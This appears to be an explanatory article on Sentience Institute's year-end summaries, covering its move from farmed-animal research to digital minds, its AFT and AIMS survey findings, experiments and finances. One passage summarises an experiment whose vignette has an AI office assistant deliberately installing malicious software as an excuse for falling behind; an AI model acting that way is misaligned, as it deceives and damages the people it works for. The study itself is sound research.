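# Sentience Institute's end-of-year summaries, 2017 to 2025: research, money, priorities and self-assessed impact

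## What are Sentience Institute's end-of-year summaries?

Sentience Institute is a small American nonprofit think tank that studies how people come to extend moral concern to new groups, such as farmed animals or artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It has published nine year-end blog posts, one for each year from 2017 to 2025, on its research, public outreach and plans. All but the first are titled "End of Year Summary", and until 2023 the institute also used them to announce how much money it hoped to raise. The newsletter on the institute's home page, *Expanding humanity's moral circle*, averages one or two emails a year, so apart from tax filings the summaries are the most regular public account of the institute's work.

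### Founding and mission

Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese founded the institute in June 2017, Witwicki as executive director and Reese as research director. They now go by Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis, and the institute's website uses the later surname even on Witwicki's December 2017 post. Both had worked for Sentience Politics, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation. In 2017 Sentience Politics split into two independent organisations, Sentience Institute and a group that kept the original name and ran political initiatives in the German-speaking countries. Much of the institute's audience and funding has come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others.

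In its launch announcement, Sentience Institute described its vision as a society that fully considers the interests of all sentient beings, "regardless of their sex, race, species, substrate, location, or any other characteristic". Witwicki used the same list in *Expanding the moral circle*, a talk from the same month. Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experience, such as pleasure and suffering. Substrate is the material in which a mind runs, so an animal with a brain and a sentient computer program would differ in substrate. The founders' vision thus allowed for artificial minds from the start, although the institute made them a focus only in late 2020.

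The institute's mission is based on the idea of the moral circle, the boundary around the beings whose interests people take into account. *Our Perspective*, a June 2023 statement of the institute's views, gives its fullest account of the concept, crediting it to Lecky in 1869 and its popularity to Singer in 1981. In the simplest version, the circle is a set of concentric rings, and people give full weight to the interests of those in the innermost ring, less weight to those further out, and none to those outside. Real circles don't always follow this pattern. For example, Americans give most birds little moral consideration but make an exception for the bald eagle, their national bird. The institute also distinguishes what people say about their moral circle from how they treat others, and one person's circle from a whole society's. It is mainly interested in the societal circle, meaning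 the laws, policies and norms that protect different beings. Moral circle expansion is the widening of that circle. Full inclusion would not require identical treatment, because different beings have different interests.

Because the mission was so broad, the founders chose to start with farmed animals. They cited recent developments, such as companies' cage-free reforms and new foods like the Impossible Burger, and demand for strategic research among the large animal charities and their funders. This placed the institute within effective animal advocacy, the part of effective altruism that looks for the most effective ways to help animals. It planned to supply other advocates with surveys, randomised trials and case studies of past social movements, and to leave rating charities to others. The founders also promised to publish financial records, a list of their mistakes and "regular updates",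 which have mainly taken the form of the end-of-year summaries.

### The nine posts

Kelly Anthis's *What We Can Do in 2018 with Your Support* (2017) reviewed the institute's first six months and asked for money to continue. Sentience Institute first used the standard title a year later, for its *2018 End of Year Summary* (2018), which is dated 26 November on the institute's blog and has no byline. Witwicki posted a copy the next day on the EA Forum, an online discussion site for effective altruists. The institute's *2019 End of Year Summary* (2019) has no byline either, and the EA Forum's page of posts about the institute, *Sentience Institute*, has no copy that might identify the writer.

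Kelly Anthis, one of the institute's two founders, was executive director for its first three years, according to a staff biography (Sentience Institute, *Kelly Anthis*). The other founder, Jacy Reese Anthis (2020), wrote the next summary, *2020 End of Year Summary*, and reported that the institute no longer employed any administrative staff. Ali Ladak (2021), a researcher at the institute, wrote *2021 End of Year Summary*. Michael Dello-Iacovo posted the forum copies of the following two, Sentience Institute (2022) and Sentience Institute (2023). Dello-Iacovo very probably wrote them too, because both end with an invitation to "email me" at an address that begins with "michael". Jacy Reese Anthis (2024) wrote *2024 End of Year Summary*, which was much shorter. Janet Pauketat (2026), a research fellow, wrote *2025 End of Year Summary* and posted it two weeks into 2026.

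| Year | Date of post | Author | Main message | Spending? | Fundraising goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 December 2017 | Kelly Anthis | First research on animal advocacy, with plans for 2018 | No, but a budget for 2018 | Yes |
| 2018 | 26 November 2018 (forum copy 27 November) | No byline; Kelly Witwicki posted the forum copy | A year of outreach around the book *The End of Animal Farming* | Yes, to date | Yes |
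| 2019 | 2 December 2019 | No byline | More attention to internal organisation, alongside research and advice to advocates | Yes, to date | Yes |
| 2020 | 27 November 2020 | Jacy Reese Anthis | Almost all money now goes to research, with an eye to the far future | Yes, to date | Yes |
| 2021 | 26 November 2021 | Ali Ladak | Artificial sentience joins farmed animals as a second focus | Yes, to date | Yes |
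| 2022 | 25 November 2022 | Michael Dello-Iacovo (forum copy) | Digital minds are the main focus; funding is in doubt | Yes, to date | Yes |
| 2023 | 27 November 2023 | Michael Dello-Iacovo (forum copy) | Public opinion on AI before and after ChatGPT | Yes, to date | Yes |
| 2024 | 5 December 2024 | Jacy Reese Anthis | Society must prepare for digital minds; four research topics | No | No |
| 2025 | 14 January 2026 | Janet Pauketat | Papers on how people see and relate to AI | No | No |

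Sentience Institute does not seem to have published a 2026 summary as of early December 2026. The last one came so late that this doesn't indicate the series has stopped.

Some terms in the table changed along with the institute's interests. From 2020 the institute called its approach longtermist, meaning that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in deciding what to do now. Its usual name for its second focus in 2020 and 2021 was artificial sentience, which means sentience in artificial entities such as AI systems. Digital minds, the usual term since 2022, is broader. The 2023 definition covers AIs that "have or are perceived as having" faculties such as reasoning, agency and sentience, and the 2024 and 2025 definitions cover systems that "appear to have" such faculties. A chatbot can therefore count as a digital mind if people perceive it as having these faculties, and the institute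 can study their reactions without first settling whether it does.

### The usual parts and how they changed

The 2017 post differs from the later ones in form as well as title. In it, Kelly Anthis went through the institute's projects one at a time, explaining for most of them what the institute had hoped for, what it had learned and, in several cases, what made her doubt the value of the result. Later posts have little of this. The posts from 2018 to 2023 share a structure, with a short introduction followed by finished research, research under way, outreach, spending and, at the end, "room for more funding", which is the amount of extra money an organisation says it could spend well.

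Finished research takes up the most space in most years. In 2018 it was little more than a list of titles, but from 2020 the institute usually added a few lines on each project's findings, including ones unwelcome to advocates. Jacy Reese Anthis reported in 2020 that telling people about plant-based and cultured meat had reduced their opposition to animal farming. Sentience Institute (2021), the forum copy of the next year's post, includes an experiment that asked people to take the perspective of a farmed pig or an artificial entity and found no overall effect on moral attitudes. Unlike the 2017 post, these entries seldom discuss whether a study was worth doing.

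The lists of research under way are also useful because readers can compare them with the following year's post. In 2019 the institute named five unfinished projects and gave an expected publication date for each. The 2020 post lists four of them as accomplishments, including a case study of the American movement against the death penalty and a review of research on health behaviour. The fifth was a repeat of the institute's 2017 survey on animal farming, and the 2020 post lists only a draft paper based on the survey data. Some projects ran much further over schedule. The health review was already on the 2018 list of work to come "in coming months", and a paper on the nature of consciousness that the institute expected in late 2021 was still unfinished that November. The 2022 and 2023 posts replace the dated list with a reference to the institute's research agenda.

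Outreach covers press articles, talks, podcasts and private advice. How much of the post it takes up depends on events. The forum copy of the 2018 summary, Sentience Institute (2018), lists nineteen articles by or about Jacy Reese, whose book on the end of animal farming came out that month, along with one research report and four blog posts. By 2022 the entries were mostly about building a research field, such as a call between organisations working on digital minds. The advisory work is harder to check than an article or a podcast episode, because the institute usually leaves out the names. In 2019 it advised "four new nonprofits, and a cultivated meat startup", and it described several movement leaders as avid readers without identifying them or the decisions they had changed.

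The sections on money are brief. The institute reported its total spending and roughly how it was divided among research, outreach and administration. Under room for more funding, it set a goal, explained what a new researcher would cost or how many good applicants it had turned away, and often gave a higher amount that it believed it could use equally well. In some years it also said how long it could keep operating on the money it already had (its runway).

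The posts for 2024 and 2025 no longer include a list of outreach, a spending total or a target. Jacy Reese Anthis wrote that the 2024 post "will be short because our noses are to the grindstone", and thanked donors in particular because "our focus on research has left us with limited time for fundraising". The post kept an introduction on the urgency of the subject and a summary of four lines of research, including the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the institute has put to US adults repeatedly since 2021. Pauketat's post for 2025 has the same structure, with diagrams from recent papers and a sentence on the older Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) survey, the institute's repeated poll on animal farming.

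Lack of time can explain why the list of talks disappeared, but it is a weaker explanation for the missing spending total, which would take one line. Kelly Anthis used the same idiom in the first post, saying that staff had had their "noses to the grindstone", yet that post is one of the most detailed in the series. For recent years, readers can find total spending only in the tax filings on the institute's transparency page, Sentience Institute's *Transparency*.

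### Appeals to donors

Most of the summaries were fundraising letters as well as reports. The title of the first one included a request for support, and the title of its forum copy had "Room for Funding" instead. In the heading at the end of the 2018 post, the institute urged readers to help it reach its target by the end of the year. From 2021 to 2023 it tied its goal to the "giving season", when many donors decide on their gifts, which it counted as November to January. In the two latest posts it still asked for donations but didn't name a sum, and it didn't publish the 2025 post until the middle of January.

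Posting on the EA Forum put the appeal before likely donors and let them ask questions, though few did. The forum's page on the institute has copies of five summaries, for 2017, 2018 and 2021 to 2023, with eight comments in total. Five are on the 2021 post, which one commenter took mainly as evidence that small nonprofits were still short of money when many effective altruists believed the movement had plenty.

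The institute wrote most of its summaries with a month of the year left, so that donors could read them before deciding on their donations. Headings often reflect this, as in "Accomplishments in 2020 (To Date)". Work from December can therefore end up in the next year's summary or in neither. A podcast episode from December 2022 is in the 2023 summary, but an essay on longtermism and animal farming, listed as forthcoming in the 2022 summary and published that December, is missing from the 2023 list.

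Each spending total from 2018 to 2023 also covers the year only up to the time of writing, so it is a poor substitute for an annual account. On 25 November 2022 the institute had spent $154,362 "so far this year". Its tax filing for the whole of 2022, as republished in Civic Intelligence's web profile *Sentience Institute Inc*, lists expenses of $171,641. The summary's figure is about 10 per cent lower, which is roughly the difference five more weeks of ordinary spending would make.

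## How did the institute's priorities move from farmed animals to digital minds?

For its first three years, Sentience Institute worked almost entirely on farmed animals. It added artificial sentience as a second focus in late 2020 and made digital minds its main focus in 2022. By 2023 its remaining work on animals depended on donations earmarked for it.

### Advice for animal advocates

The institute chose its early projects to help animal advocates decide between strategies. In October 2017 it asked a census-balanced sample of US adults about animal farming, and 47 per cent supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Kelly Anthis concluded that advocates should call for new laws more often than for changes in people's diets, and that they could make stronger demands, such as an end to factory farming. The survey became the first round of the Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) survey.

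Other projects looked for lessons in history. J. Mohorčich, the institute's first hire, studied the rise of nuclear power in France as a model for clean meat, which is grown from animal cells. The study suggested that restricting the supply of an old product can do a lot to help its replacement, and that technical assurances about safety can backfire, perhaps because they make the fears seem reasonable. Kelly Anthis studied the British movement that ended the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. She advised campaigning for a law that the public would accept more easily than abolition but would still shrink the industry substantially, and presenting welfare reforms as steps towards ending the industry. Both studies mostly confirmed what the institute already believed.

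Jacy Reese's 2018 book, *The End of Animal Farming*, presented these ideas to a wider public. Reese expected the biggest changes to come from companies that make cheap, close imitations of meat, dairy and eggs, rather than from niche products for vegetarians. The institute also published a report on genetically modified foods that year. In 2019 Sentience Institute described its core work as research and outreach to "inform and support advocates for social change", and none of its unfinished projects concerned AI.

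But the founders were already thinking about AI, at the time mainly as a competing cause. Sentience Institute (2018) listed an essay from that February in which Reese argued that moral circle expansion should come before AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### A second focus becomes the main one

The change first appears in the 2020 post. Jacy Reese Anthis wrote that the institute wanted the moral circle to keep expanding after the end of factory farming, to groups such as wild animals and artificial sentient beings. The unfinished projects included a literature review on the moral consideration of artificial entities and a paper on consciousness. The finished research was still about animals and social movements, including a study of the American prisoners' rights movement, a useful comparison because prisoners, like animals, depend heavily on allies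 to campaign for them.

Sentience Institute (2021) dated the second focus to late 2020 and promised to continue its work on farmed animals alongside it. The 2021 research list covers both about equally, with a case study of the Fair Trade movement and new AFT results as well as the finished literature review and four blog posts on artificial sentience. A year later, Sentience Institute called building the field of digital minds research its main focus, and thanked the donors "most excited about" farmed animals for keeping that programme going. In 2023 it referred to factory farming as "our focus before 2021". The 2024 post doesn't mention animal farming. But AFT has outlasted the other animal projects, and Pauketat reported that data collection continued through 2025.

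### The reasons for the change

Jamie Harris, a researcher at the institute, made its fullest argument for the new focus in *The Importance of Artificial Sentience* (2021). Harris started with a thought experiment in which doctors gradually replace a patient's diseased neurons with chips that work in the same way, until no biological neurons are left. If the patient still feels, thinks and acts as before, an entirely artificial brain can be sentient. Harris also argued that future societies might create vast numbers of artificial minds, perhaps the equivalent of many trillions of human lives, so their welfare would matter greatly even if only a small proportion were sentient. Some might live very well, but Harris saw reasons to fear widespread suffering.

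Harris argued for starting early. Academic and political interest in the moral status of AI was small but growing, and Harris thought people who joined the discussion at that stage could affect how it developed. For the same reason, mistakes could be harmful. Harris therefore advised against campaigning to the general public and recommended research first, along with outreach to academics and to advocates for other neglected groups.

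Eight months later, *Prioritization Questions for Artificial Sentience* (Harris, 2021) set out the questions on which the case for prioritizing artificial sentience depends. Someone who rejects longtermism might reject the priority too, because most artificial sentience, if it ever exists, will probably exist in the very long-term future. Even a longtermist could doubt that the institute should concentrate on preventing suffering, or that changing people's values is a good way to do so. Success might also do harm in some cases. For example, if powerful actors came to care about digital minds, others could blackmail them by threatening to make those minds suffer. Harris did not try to answer these questions, and by then the institute had been working on artificial sentience for about a year.

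Ali Ladak gave more practical reasons when a reader of the 2021 post asked why the institute was making the change. In 2017 the founders hadn't expected to raise much money for work on artificial sentience. Farmed animal advocacy was growing quickly and faced a lot of uncertainty, and nobody was doing projects advocates had discussed, such as social movement case studies and a nationally representative survey. By 2021 other organisations, including Faunalytics and Rethink Priorities, were doing much more research on farmed animals. Wild animal welfare also had its own groups, but Ladak knew of basically no organisation building a field around artificial sentience.

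Ladak's answer makes the original choice of farmed animals look partly tactical. The 2021 post describes them only as an important, tractable and neglected cause. The institute's own research partly supports the claim that the new field needed help. Its literature review found 294 relevant academic items but little empirical social science, and its 2022 history of research on AI rights found that the different groups of scholars had rarely cited one another until the 2010s. But the review also found rapid growth, so the field might have developed without the institute. Harris listed neglectedness as one of the open questions.

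Events then made the subject seem more urgent. The institute's 2022 post cited rapid progress in image generators and language models, and two news stories about AI sentience. In February, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". News coverage was heavier when Google later fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. ChatGPT came out five days after the 2022 post, and in 2023 the institute said that the attention ChatGPT received had shown how important it was to understand human-AI interaction.

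These events also changed the institute's argument for studying digital minds. The 2022 post is the last in which it called its research longtermist. By 2024 Jacy Reese Anthis was writing that society "will soon coexist with a new class of beings", whether AI reached human level within a decade or improved only gradually. This reason does not depend on longtermism. LaMDA and ChatGPT showed that people would form relationships with AI while arguing about whether it was sentient, though neither showed that it was.

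### New terms and new readers

The change from "artificial sentience" to the broader term "digital minds" suited this evidence, which is about people's reactions to AI. The institute remains interested in whether AI can be sentient. In 2022 it published a survey of books on artificial consciousness and a conference paper on what the word "conscious" means, and in 2023 it supported a paper on how to detect and prevent digital suffering. But most of the research in the 2024 and 2025 posts is about how people perceive and react to AI. Advocates can learn from such studies which AI systems people are likely to care about, but not which systems deserve that concern.

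The intended readers changed too. In its first years the institute mostly published reports for advocates on its own website. By its 2020 post, it had a paper in the journal *Palgrave Communications*, and Google Scholar listed its main reports. In 2021 it published in *Futures* and *Science and Engineering Ethics*, and by 2024 its main outlets were conferences on human-computer interaction. This shift fits Harris's advice to approach researchers before the public. It also fits the institute's review of social movements, in which it favoured starting with a credible, professional movement.

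The institute's recommendations changed as its readers did. Kelly Anthis had told advocates which demands to make, whereas the recent papers mostly offer lessons for people who design or regulate AI.

### What the surveys found

AFT and AIMS both measure what Americans say about beings outside the usual moral circle. In AFT, opposition to animal farming was broadly stable between 2017 and 2020, although after the first survey fewer people counted animal farming among the most important social issues. In 2021, 49.1 per cent supported a ban on slaughterhouses and 74.6 per cent said they were uncomfortable with the industry.

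The institute also tested whether welfare reforms make people more or less opposed to animal farming. Each of the 1,520 participants read about current farming, reforms such as cage-free eggs, or an unrelated topic. Those who read about current farming were slightly more opposed than those who read about the unrelated topic, by 0.17 standard deviations. Those who read about reforms did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so the experiment did not show whether reforms increase or reduce opposition.

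In the first AIMS survey, in 2021, about 75 per cent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48 per cent that they deserve a place in the moral circle. In 2023, 68 per cent agreed that people must not cause unnecessary suffering to large language models if the models develop the capacity to suffer, and 39 per cent supported a "bill of rights" for sentient AIs. One in five respondents thought that some AIs were already sentient, and one in ten thought ChatGPT was.

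In the 2023 post, the institute wrote that Americans expressed "significantly more moral concern for AI" than before ChatGPT. However, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) singled out only nine of 93 comparisons between the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys as statistically significant. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presented the AIMS results as the first nationally representative data on sentient AI. In the 2025 post, Pauketat wrote that concern had already been surprisingly high in 2021.

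*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the newest results, from a late 2024 survey of 1,099 adults drawn from panels matched to the US census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Sixty-six per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023 and 58 per cent in 2021. Support for a ban is compatible with concern for AI welfare, since someone who thinks a sentient AI would deserve protection may prefer that nobody builds one. Seventeen per cent thought that sentient AI already exists.

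In these percentages, the institute counts "somewhat agree" as agreement and leaves out people who answered "no opinion". Survey answers may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In the 2024 AIMS sample, 90 per cent of people described themselves as meat-eaters, so many of the Americans who say in the AFT survey that they would ban slaughterhouses presumably eat meat. Respondents might likewise not act on their promises to respect sentient AIs, which would require nothing of most of them today.

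### What the experiments found

Other studies examined why people care about some AIs more than others. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment, a market-research method in which people choose between descriptions that differ in several features at once. Each of 1,163 US participants saw 13 pairs of AIs and decided which AI in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of 11 features, with levels that varied at random. The researchers described behaviour, such as expressing emotions, rather than feelings, so that people who think AIs can't feel could still answer.

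All 11 features affected participants' choices. The table shows how much more likely participants were to choose an AI with the highest level of a feature than one without it.

| Feature | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
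| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence (compared with "somewhat") | 8.4 |

The eleventh feature was the AI's purpose. Participants were 8 to 12 points less likely to choose an AI built for business, entertainment or scientific experiments than one built for companionship.

The four strongest features all concern how an AI treats or responds to others. Ladak and colleagues suggested that people see AIs as a threat and reserve their concern for those that seem friendly, but they did not test this explanation. Participants had to choose one AI from every pair, even if they thought harming either would be perfectly acceptable. The results therefore rank AIs against one another and don't show how much moral concern people have for any of them.

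An AI's bad behaviour can also affect how people see other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested this in two experiments. Participants read about a human or AI office assistant who either deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind or installed ordinary work software. They then used a seven-point scale to rate how likely the assistant and its group were to act immorally, and also rated how much moral concern each deserved.

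In the first experiment, with 720 people, the harmful act damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants and human assistants by similar amounts. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. The average immorality rating for AIs was 2.51 after the ordinary act and 3.61 after the harmful one. The rating for humans hardly changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Moral concern for AIs also fell, while the change for humans was not significant.

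The title's claim that people judge "all AIs for the actions of one" fits these results, but "double standard" needs a qualification. Even after the harmful act, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally, though one example changed their minds more easily about AIs than about humans. Manoli and colleagues thought that people may see AIs as more alike than humans are. However, they changed several things at once between the experiments, including the name and the breadth of the groups, so they could not tell which of these mattered.

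Both papers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, so their results call for some caution. For the 2026 AIMS report, Pauketat and colleagues gave the survey to 1,510 Prolific users as well as the main sample, and the two groups differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions. Prolific users had less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it, and only 57 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. Adjusting for demographic differences did little to narrow the gap in moral concern. This is a smaller problem for experiments than for opinion polls, because experimenters compare groups drawn from the same pool, but effects could still be larger or smaller among the general public.

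The papers in the 2025 post cover a wider range of topics. Bullock and colleagues used AIMS data to study support for regulation, and found that it was related to people's trust in government, AI companies and AI systems, and to the risks they saw. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) used the first two waves of the survey to study the psychology behind people's expectations of a future with widespread sentient AI. In another paper, Ladak and colleagues compared how people perceive the minds and moral standing of 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities, because many earlier studies had treated AI as a single thing.

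The institute has also begun to study people who already have close relationships with AI. Manoli and colleagues surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, and described digital companionship as an emerging form of relationship. A related preprint, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), distinguishes between seeing an AI as autonomous, as people may with an agent that completes tasks alone, and seeing it as sentient, as they may with a companion that responds to feelings. Pauketat reported that the two impressions lead to different reactions.

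## What do the summaries show about money and staff?

Sentience Institute spent about $1.2 million from 2018 to 2024, and never more than $265,000 in one year. The table compares the totals in the summaries with full-year figures from the tax filings republished by Civic Intelligence.

| Year | Spent by date of summary | Research / outreach / administration | Fundraising goal | Spent in full year | Income in full year | Assets at year end |
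|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Not given | Not given | $185,000 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | About $190,000 | 44 / 38 / 18% | $180,000 | $188,418 | $184,785 | $35,930 |
| 2019 | $182,261 | Chart only | $120,000 | $192,618 | $311,462 | $154,634 |
| 2020 | $85,363 | 87 / 9 / 3% | $90,000 | $94,613 | $137,812 | $197,833 |
| 2021 | $109,825 | 88.9 / 5.4 / 5.6% | $90,000 | $121,561 | $215,039 | $339,739 |
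| 2022 | $154,362 | 85 / 10 / 5% | $90,000 | $171,641 | $210,779 | $310,867 |
| 2023 | $227,762 | 73 / 5 / 22% | $150,000 | $264,043 | $188,945 | $349,145 |
| 2024 | Not given | Not given | None | $164,090 | $53,363 | $378,582 |

From 2019 to 2023, the totals in the summaries are 5 to 14 per cent below those in the filings, which is plausible with a few weeks of the year left. For 2018, the summary's total is higher than the filing's. Rounding alone can't explain this, because December's costs should have taken the full-year figure well above $190,000. Some early costs may have gone through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that collected donations for the institute before the institute had its own charitable status.

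Sentience Institute's fundraising goal fell by half between 2018 and 2020 and then stayed at $90,000 for three years. Over those three years, the amount the institute believed it could spend about equally well rose from $180,000 to $300,000. When it published its 2019 summary, it already had commitments for $87,500 of its $120,000 goal. But it never reported in a later summary whether an appeal had reached its goal. Readers can't tell from the filings either, because each calendar year's income includes parts of two giving seasons.

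### The first budget

The first post has the only itemised budget in the series. In the forum copy, Sentience Institute (2017) expected to spend about $227,000 in 2018. Salaries came to $164,500, at $42,000 a year each for three people all year and a fourth from February. Employment taxes and insurance added $24,000, surveys and randomised trials $20,000, and conferences $7,600. The three existing staff lived in New York and had no office, so the institute budgeted $2,000 for them to have lunch together every two weeks. The remaining items totalled less than $9,000.

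The institute already had $42,000 from the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Centre for Effective Altruism and private donors, which left $185,000 to raise. With $119,000 it could have kept its three staff but probably not hired a fourth. It budgeted nothing for a reserve, because it planned to keep raising money during the year.

According to the tax filing, the institute spent about $39,000 less than it had planned. The fourth person joined in late summer instead of February, which would have saved $20,000 to $25,000 in salary.

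### Research, outreach and administration

Research rose from 44 per cent of spending in 2018 to 87 per cent in 2020 because total spending fell by more than half. The amount spent on research also fell, from about $84,000 to $74,000. Nearly all of the cuts were to outreach and administration. Outreach fell from about $72,000 in 2018, the year of the book tour, to less than $8,000 in 2020, and administration fell from about $34,000 to less than $3,000.

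Anthis explained that the institute had finished setting itself up as a charity and had few operating expenses, such as website hosting and postage. The 3 per cent for administration may leave out some of the work, though, since the remaining staff still had to recruit and raise money. Sentience Institute recorded in its public list of mistakes that it spent a lot of time with customer support teams because of a payroll error in 2020.

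Research spending then more than doubled, to about $166,000 by November 2023. Administrative spending grew even faster, from roughly $8,000 in 2022 to $50,000 in 2023. Sentience Institute published the new share without commenting on the increase. In 2022 it listed insurance, software and a virtual office as its administrative expenses, but in 2023 it wrote that staff time was the main expense in every category. The extra $42,000 is close to a full-time salary. One person may have taken on mostly administrative work, or the institute may have begun to count existing work differently. The money can't have come mainly from outreach, where spending fell by only about $4,000.

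### Applicants and hires

Only the first two posts give the size of the team, which was three people in late 2017 and four a year later. The team then seems to have shrunk. According to Civic Intelligence, the best-paid officer earned $52,596 in 2020, more than half of what the institute spent that year.

Cause IQ, a website that compiles data on American nonprofits, lists one Sentience Institute employee for 2022, although the institute hired three people that year. The count probably leaves out staff abroad. The institute had staff in the United States, Britain, Greece and Australia when it advertised for a researcher in 2023, at a salary of $50,000 to $65,000.

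Most of the summaries include the argument that the institute could find more good researchers than it could afford. In 2020 it received 123 applications and hired one person. Anthis wrote that the institute would have been very happy to hire at least seven of the applicants, including that one. A year later Ladak put the number for the same round at "5–15". In early 2022 the institute hired one of 108 applicants for a generalist job and two of 98 for research jobs, and said it would gladly have hired at least five more from each group. In 2023, 119 people applied for a research position, and the institute would have made offers to several of them if it had had more money.

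The institute put the cost of a new hire at about $55,000 a year in 2019 and 2020, and $60,000 in 2021. The 2022 figure is less clear. The institute wrote that every $75,000 beyond its goal would pay for "at least 2–3 top-tier researchers", and it set an upper limit of $300,000. This makes sense only if $75,000 pays for one researcher, since the $210,000 between the goal and the upper limit would then pay for nearly three.

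### Was money the limit?

The claim about applicants is plausible, though it depends on the institute's opinion of people, most of whom never worked there. The claim about money is convincing for 2018. The institute wanted to start 2019 with enough to pay its existing staff for nine months, but its assets at the end of December would have covered little more than two months of spending.

The claim is weaker for 2019 to 2022, when the institute's income exceeded its spending every year, by about $295,000 in total. That would have employed another researcher for almost five years at $60,000 a year. Ladak called the institute "highly funding-constrained" in November 2021, but it ended that year with $339,739, almost three times what it had spent that year. In a reply to a comment on the forum copy, Sentience Institute acknowledged that it received "quite a bit of funding".

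The institute had good reasons not to spend all of this. Many donors give in December, so assets at the end of the year include money meant for the next one. One good year of donations also can't guarantee a researcher's salary in later years, and the institute considered its funding unusually uncertain in 2020 and 2021. Still, the size of the team depended partly on how large a reserve the institute chose to keep. Donors could not judge that choice from the summaries, which mention a "solid runway" in 2019 and 2020 but never the amount. The reserve proved useful in 2023 and 2024, when the institute spent about $186,000 more than it took in.

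### Grants and the funders' reasons

The fullest outside assessments of the institute come from EA Funds, a platform that pools donations and lets specialists distribute them. In EA Funds' *November 2017* (2017), the manager of its Animal Welfare Fund explained a "small experimental grant" of $10,000 to the institute. The manager thought the farmed animal movement needed more high-quality research but didn't yet know whether the institute would provide it. The survey of American attitudes and the two founders had impressed the manager, and the institute needed money immediately.

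EA Funds' *March 2018* (2018) then reported a much larger grant of $70,000. The manager was still unsure whether the institute would succeed in expanding the moral circle, but made the grant because the institute was useful to effective animal advocacy. The manager cited work including its data on factory farming, its case studies of the antislavery movement and nuclear power, and its essays for effective altruists. The money was meant to pay one researcher for a year, although the institute could spend it as it liked. EA Funds paid both grants in 2018. If they went through the institute's own accounts, they made up 43 per cent of its income that year.

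Four years later the institute received $50,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on humanity's long-term prospects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) organised the grant round, in which five people estimated the value of giving more money to each applicant. The fund published no reasons specific to the institute. Its process favours projects that at least one of the five is excited to fund, so a grant doesn't mean they all agreed. The fund marks grants that any of the five publicly opposed, and this one has no mark.

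Cause IQ lists several other grants without dates, including $50,000 from Founders Pledge for general support and $25,000 from the Mercatus Center. It also lists $60,100 from Fidelity's charitable fund and $50,000 from Vanguard's. Both run donor-advised funds, in which individuals recommend where their money goes, so the original donors remain anonymous.

### Why fundraising was difficult

The institute caused some of its early problems itself. In its list of mistakes, it criticised its first pitch, from May 2017, for typos and for not making clear which projects mattered most. In 2018 Kelly Anthis overlooked a moderately large donation and so did not thank the donor promptly. The application for charitable status also took too long, partly because of an error on a form. The delay in setting up the organisation had already postponed its first hire.

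The move towards artificial sentience brought another funding difficulty. Ladak wrote in 2021 that the institute's work combined animal farming, AI, social change and longtermism, and so fell outside "many traditional funding systems". In its reply on the forum, the institute added that its approach wasn't well established among either animal advocates or longtermists. Funders from both groups, including EA Funds and Tallinn, did support it at different times.

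Then FTX collapsed in November 2022, two weeks before that year's summary. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange and, by the institute's account, one of the two largest funders in effective altruism. The institute didn't say it had received money from FTX, but it expected to suffer because many other organisations were now looking for new donors, which left the remaining funders with less to spare.

The institute had prepared for such an event by saving enough to cover more than 12 months of expenses. This put it at a disadvantage when some funders offered emergency grants to organisations harmed by the collapse, because they gave priority to those with smaller reserves. The institute listed this among its mistakes, although a smaller reserve would have left it dependent on funders it couldn't count on.

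The 2022 list also includes a rejected application for a large research grant, but not the funder's name or the amount. The institute had emphasised its open-mindedness and flexibility, while the funder wanted evidence of commitment, core skills and specific plans. Someone also suggested the institute should have asked for money to hire a particular researcher. The institute was unsure how far to apply these lessons to other funders.

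### Fewer donations, larger investments

Income fell by 10 per cent in 2023, to $188,945, while spending rose by more than half. In that year's summary, the institute blamed the continuing effects of FTX's collapse and competition from many new AI organisations. In 2024 income fell by another 72 per cent, to $53,363, of which $46,641 was donations. The filing doesn't show whether donors had lost interest or the institute, which Anthis described as busy with research, had mostly stopped asking for money.

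Spending also fell, to $164,090. The institute spent $81,805 on salaries and benefits and $53,696 on activities outside the United States, which may include pay for staff abroad. Neither founder received pay as a director. The institute classed all its spending as programme expenses, so the filing has no separate administration figure to add to those in the summaries.

In 2024 the institute spent $110,727 more than it took in, but its assets grew by $29,437 because its investments gained $140,164 in value. That gain equalled 40 per cent of the institute's assets at the start of the year. It was unrealised, because the institute had not yet sold the investments, and their value could fall again. Investments seem to have lost value in 2022, when assets shrank by about $29,000 even though income exceeded spending by $39,000. At the end of 2024 the institute held enough to cover more than two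 years of spending at that year's rate, provided the investments kept their value.

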